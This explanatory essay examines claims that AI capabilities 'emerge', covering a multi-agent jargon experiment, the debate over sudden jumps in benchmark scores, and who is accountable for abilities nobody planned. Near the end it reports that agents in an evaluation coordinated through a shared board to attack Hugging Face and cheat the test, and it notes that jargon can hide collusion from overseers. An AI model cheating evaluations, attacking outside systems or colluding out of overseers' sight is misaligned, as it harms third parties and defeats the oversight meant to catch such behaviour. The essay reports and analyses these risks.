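In September 2026, several news outlets reported that AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, had developed their own language. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) is typical. The reports concerned an experiment by Emergence, a New York company.

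*AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes eighty agents that spent 16 days in eight simulated worlds. Seven worlds used a single model each, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents had jobs, memories, money and reputations, and they began to share expressions. One was "cold read", meaning a check by someone with no stake in the result, which appeared 1,472 times in the mixed world. One Claude agent described a document that had survived three independent reviews as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time".

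*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) reports that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so. But the words were English, and the sentence about cold hands makes sense to anyone who knows what a cold read is. Emergence used other companies' finished models, so the expressions presumably spread through the agents' messages and memories without changing the models' weights. The company had also created conditions that favoured such expressions. SmarterArticles suggests that agents with reputations to lose had more reason to develop words for trust.

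Nobody could have predicted "cold hands", but shared expressions of some kind were likely. In 2006 Baronchelli and his colleagues published a simulation in which simple agents met in pairs, proposed names for things and gradually settled on the same names without a leader. In later experiments, groups of people and groups of language models did the same.

As Baronchelli points out, nobody has shown that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid what they were saying. "Jargon", the word used in Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026), is therefore more accurate than "secret language". Emergence ran each world only once, so it is also unclear how reliably such jargon develops. In the first days, reviewers could not follow about 55 per cent of messages from Gemini agents and 20 per cent of those from DeepSeek agents,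 while Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly readable.

In other experiments, researchers have deliberately encouraged agents to change their language. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes a scenario in which one agent is with a sick alien and has to describe the alien's symptoms to a second agent, a doctor in another place. The alien gets worse if they take too long. The researchers expected the time pressure to produce shorthand, but left the agents to invent it.

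### Abilities that appear only in large models

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined "emergent" more narrowly, as describing an ability that small models lack and large models have, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. This definition concerns how an ability changes with size, not where it came from. If a company filled its training text with addition problems and only its largest model learned to add, the ability would be both engineered and emergent in this sense. PaLM's ability to translate was apparently unplanned, but a version with one billion weights already had some of it.

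*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives a typical example from a test of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights was right 1 per cent of the time, one with 13 billion 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion 80 per cent.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that such jumps can come from the way researchers measure success. Suppose each answer has four digits, and the model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability

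$$A = p^4$$

Under these assumptions, the three models would need to get 32, 53 and 95 per cent of digits right to produce the scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent, so the sudden jump in scores corresponds to a fairly steady improvement in accuracy per digit. The largest model is also 13 times the size of the next one, so even a gradual change could look abrupt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some abilities Wei and colleagues had called emergent improved smoothly under a more continuous measure.

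Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned how widely this applies. The choice of measure also depends on how the answer will be used. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a person who needs correct sums would find only the largest of the three models useful. A smoother measure might have let developers predict the improvement, but only if they had known in advance which ability to track.

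Another explanation is that many of the jumps have a common cause. Larger models are better at using examples in a prompt, and training them to follow instructions helps them more than it helps smaller models. If so, the apparently new abilities may be one predictable improvement that shows up in many tests.

### The stricter criterion of Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell

Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergence in physics and biology means that a system has become organised so that a shorter description can still predict what it will do. They think that neither a surprise nor a jump in a score is enough to call an ability emergent. An engineer, for example, can predict the flow of water from its pressure and total mass without tracking every molecule. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small number of internal quantities that explain an ability without reference to the individual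 weights.

Showing that complex behaviour wasn't programmed in is harder for a language model than for water. Water molecules are simple and similar, so any complex pattern in their behaviour must come from their interactions. Training sets a language model's weights individually, using text that already contains facts, rules and reasoning. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that such text may have implicitly "programmed" the model. A jump in a model's score doesn't rule this out, since a conventional program may also fail completely until its last part is in place.

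The best evidence Krakauer and colleagues discuss comes from OthelloGPT, a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Its internal activity contained a representation of the board, much as Chess-GPT's did. They remain cautious because other researchers argue that OthelloGPT relies on a large collection of rules of thumb, and because there was only weak evidence that it used this representation to choose its moves.

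The 2017 sentiment unit arguably meets their criterion better, since a single number tracked sentiment and influenced what the model wrote. Radford and his colleagues chose their training text with sentiment in mind, so a capability can meet the strict criterion even when developers aimed for it. The criterion is about what formed inside the model, whereas people who say "nobody programmed it" are usually talking about what developers did.

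### Responsibility for what nobody planned

Bender argues that companies create much of the mystery themselves. Bjarnason, in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, quotes her remark that if a company keeps people ignorant of the training data, "of course system performance will be surprising". Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, made a similar point in her reply to the Bengali broadcast. Both co-wrote a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". In 2023 they and their co-authors wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders", and called for regulation requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs.

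The history of these claims strongly supports this argument. OpenAI's short disclosure about chess games, made in an appendix, did much to explain GPT-4's play, and PaLM's ability in Bengali became less mysterious once researchers found Bengali-English translations in its training text. If a company can say that an ability simply emerged, it is harder to ask whose writing the model learned from, or who should answer for the mistakes. Bender told Gizmodo that OpenAI would like to say it isn't accountable for false information from ChatGPT, and that the government could say otherwise.

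One reason to test models before release is that even developers with full access to the training text can't predict everything their model will be able to do. Krakauer and colleagues, who are sceptical about most claims of emergence, acknowledge that no theory predicts which tasks a larger model will master. Anthropic's researchers set out to show that Haiku did not plan its rhymes, and found that it did. If a harmless ability can surprise the people who built the model, so can a dangerous one, and it is better for testers to find it than for users to.

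Some problems appear only when many agents work together. Baronchelli told City St George's, his university in London, that groups of agents can develop biases that none of them has alone, and that most safety research misses this because it studies single models. In his account of an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood, agents in an OpenAI evaluation found a shared message board and used it to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, to try to cheat on the evaluation. Some recognised that this was wrong and outside their task but joined in anyway. Their shared terms helped them organise the attack but did not cause it.

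Short tests are likely to miss behaviour of this kind. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World*, which predates the reports about language, that most tests of agents resemble exams lasting minutes or hours, while agents in real use may run for weeks or months. Jargon also makes agents harder to supervise. Schmidt Sciences warns that people who can't follow agents' messages will find it harder to detect cheating or collusion.

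These arguments are compatible. A company can be responsible for an ability it did not foresee, because it chose to train and release a model knowing that such models often have unexpected abilities. Testers can use a list of training sources to decide what to look for, and their tests can reveal abilities that nobody would guess from the list. Tests alone can mislead, since GPT-4o looked hopeless at chess until someone found the right prompt. Melanie Mitchell asks for disclosure, testing and independent evaluation, because outsiders can't reproduce the results that companies publish about their own models.

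The underlying disagreement is about priorities. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and warned of "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand or predict. Venkatasubramanian told VentureBeat that such fears distract from existing harms, such as automated systems that led to Black taxpayers being audited at three times the rate of white ones. His concern about distraction is reasonable, but the Hugging Face attack shows that unplanned behaviour by AI agents is no longer a hypothetical harm.
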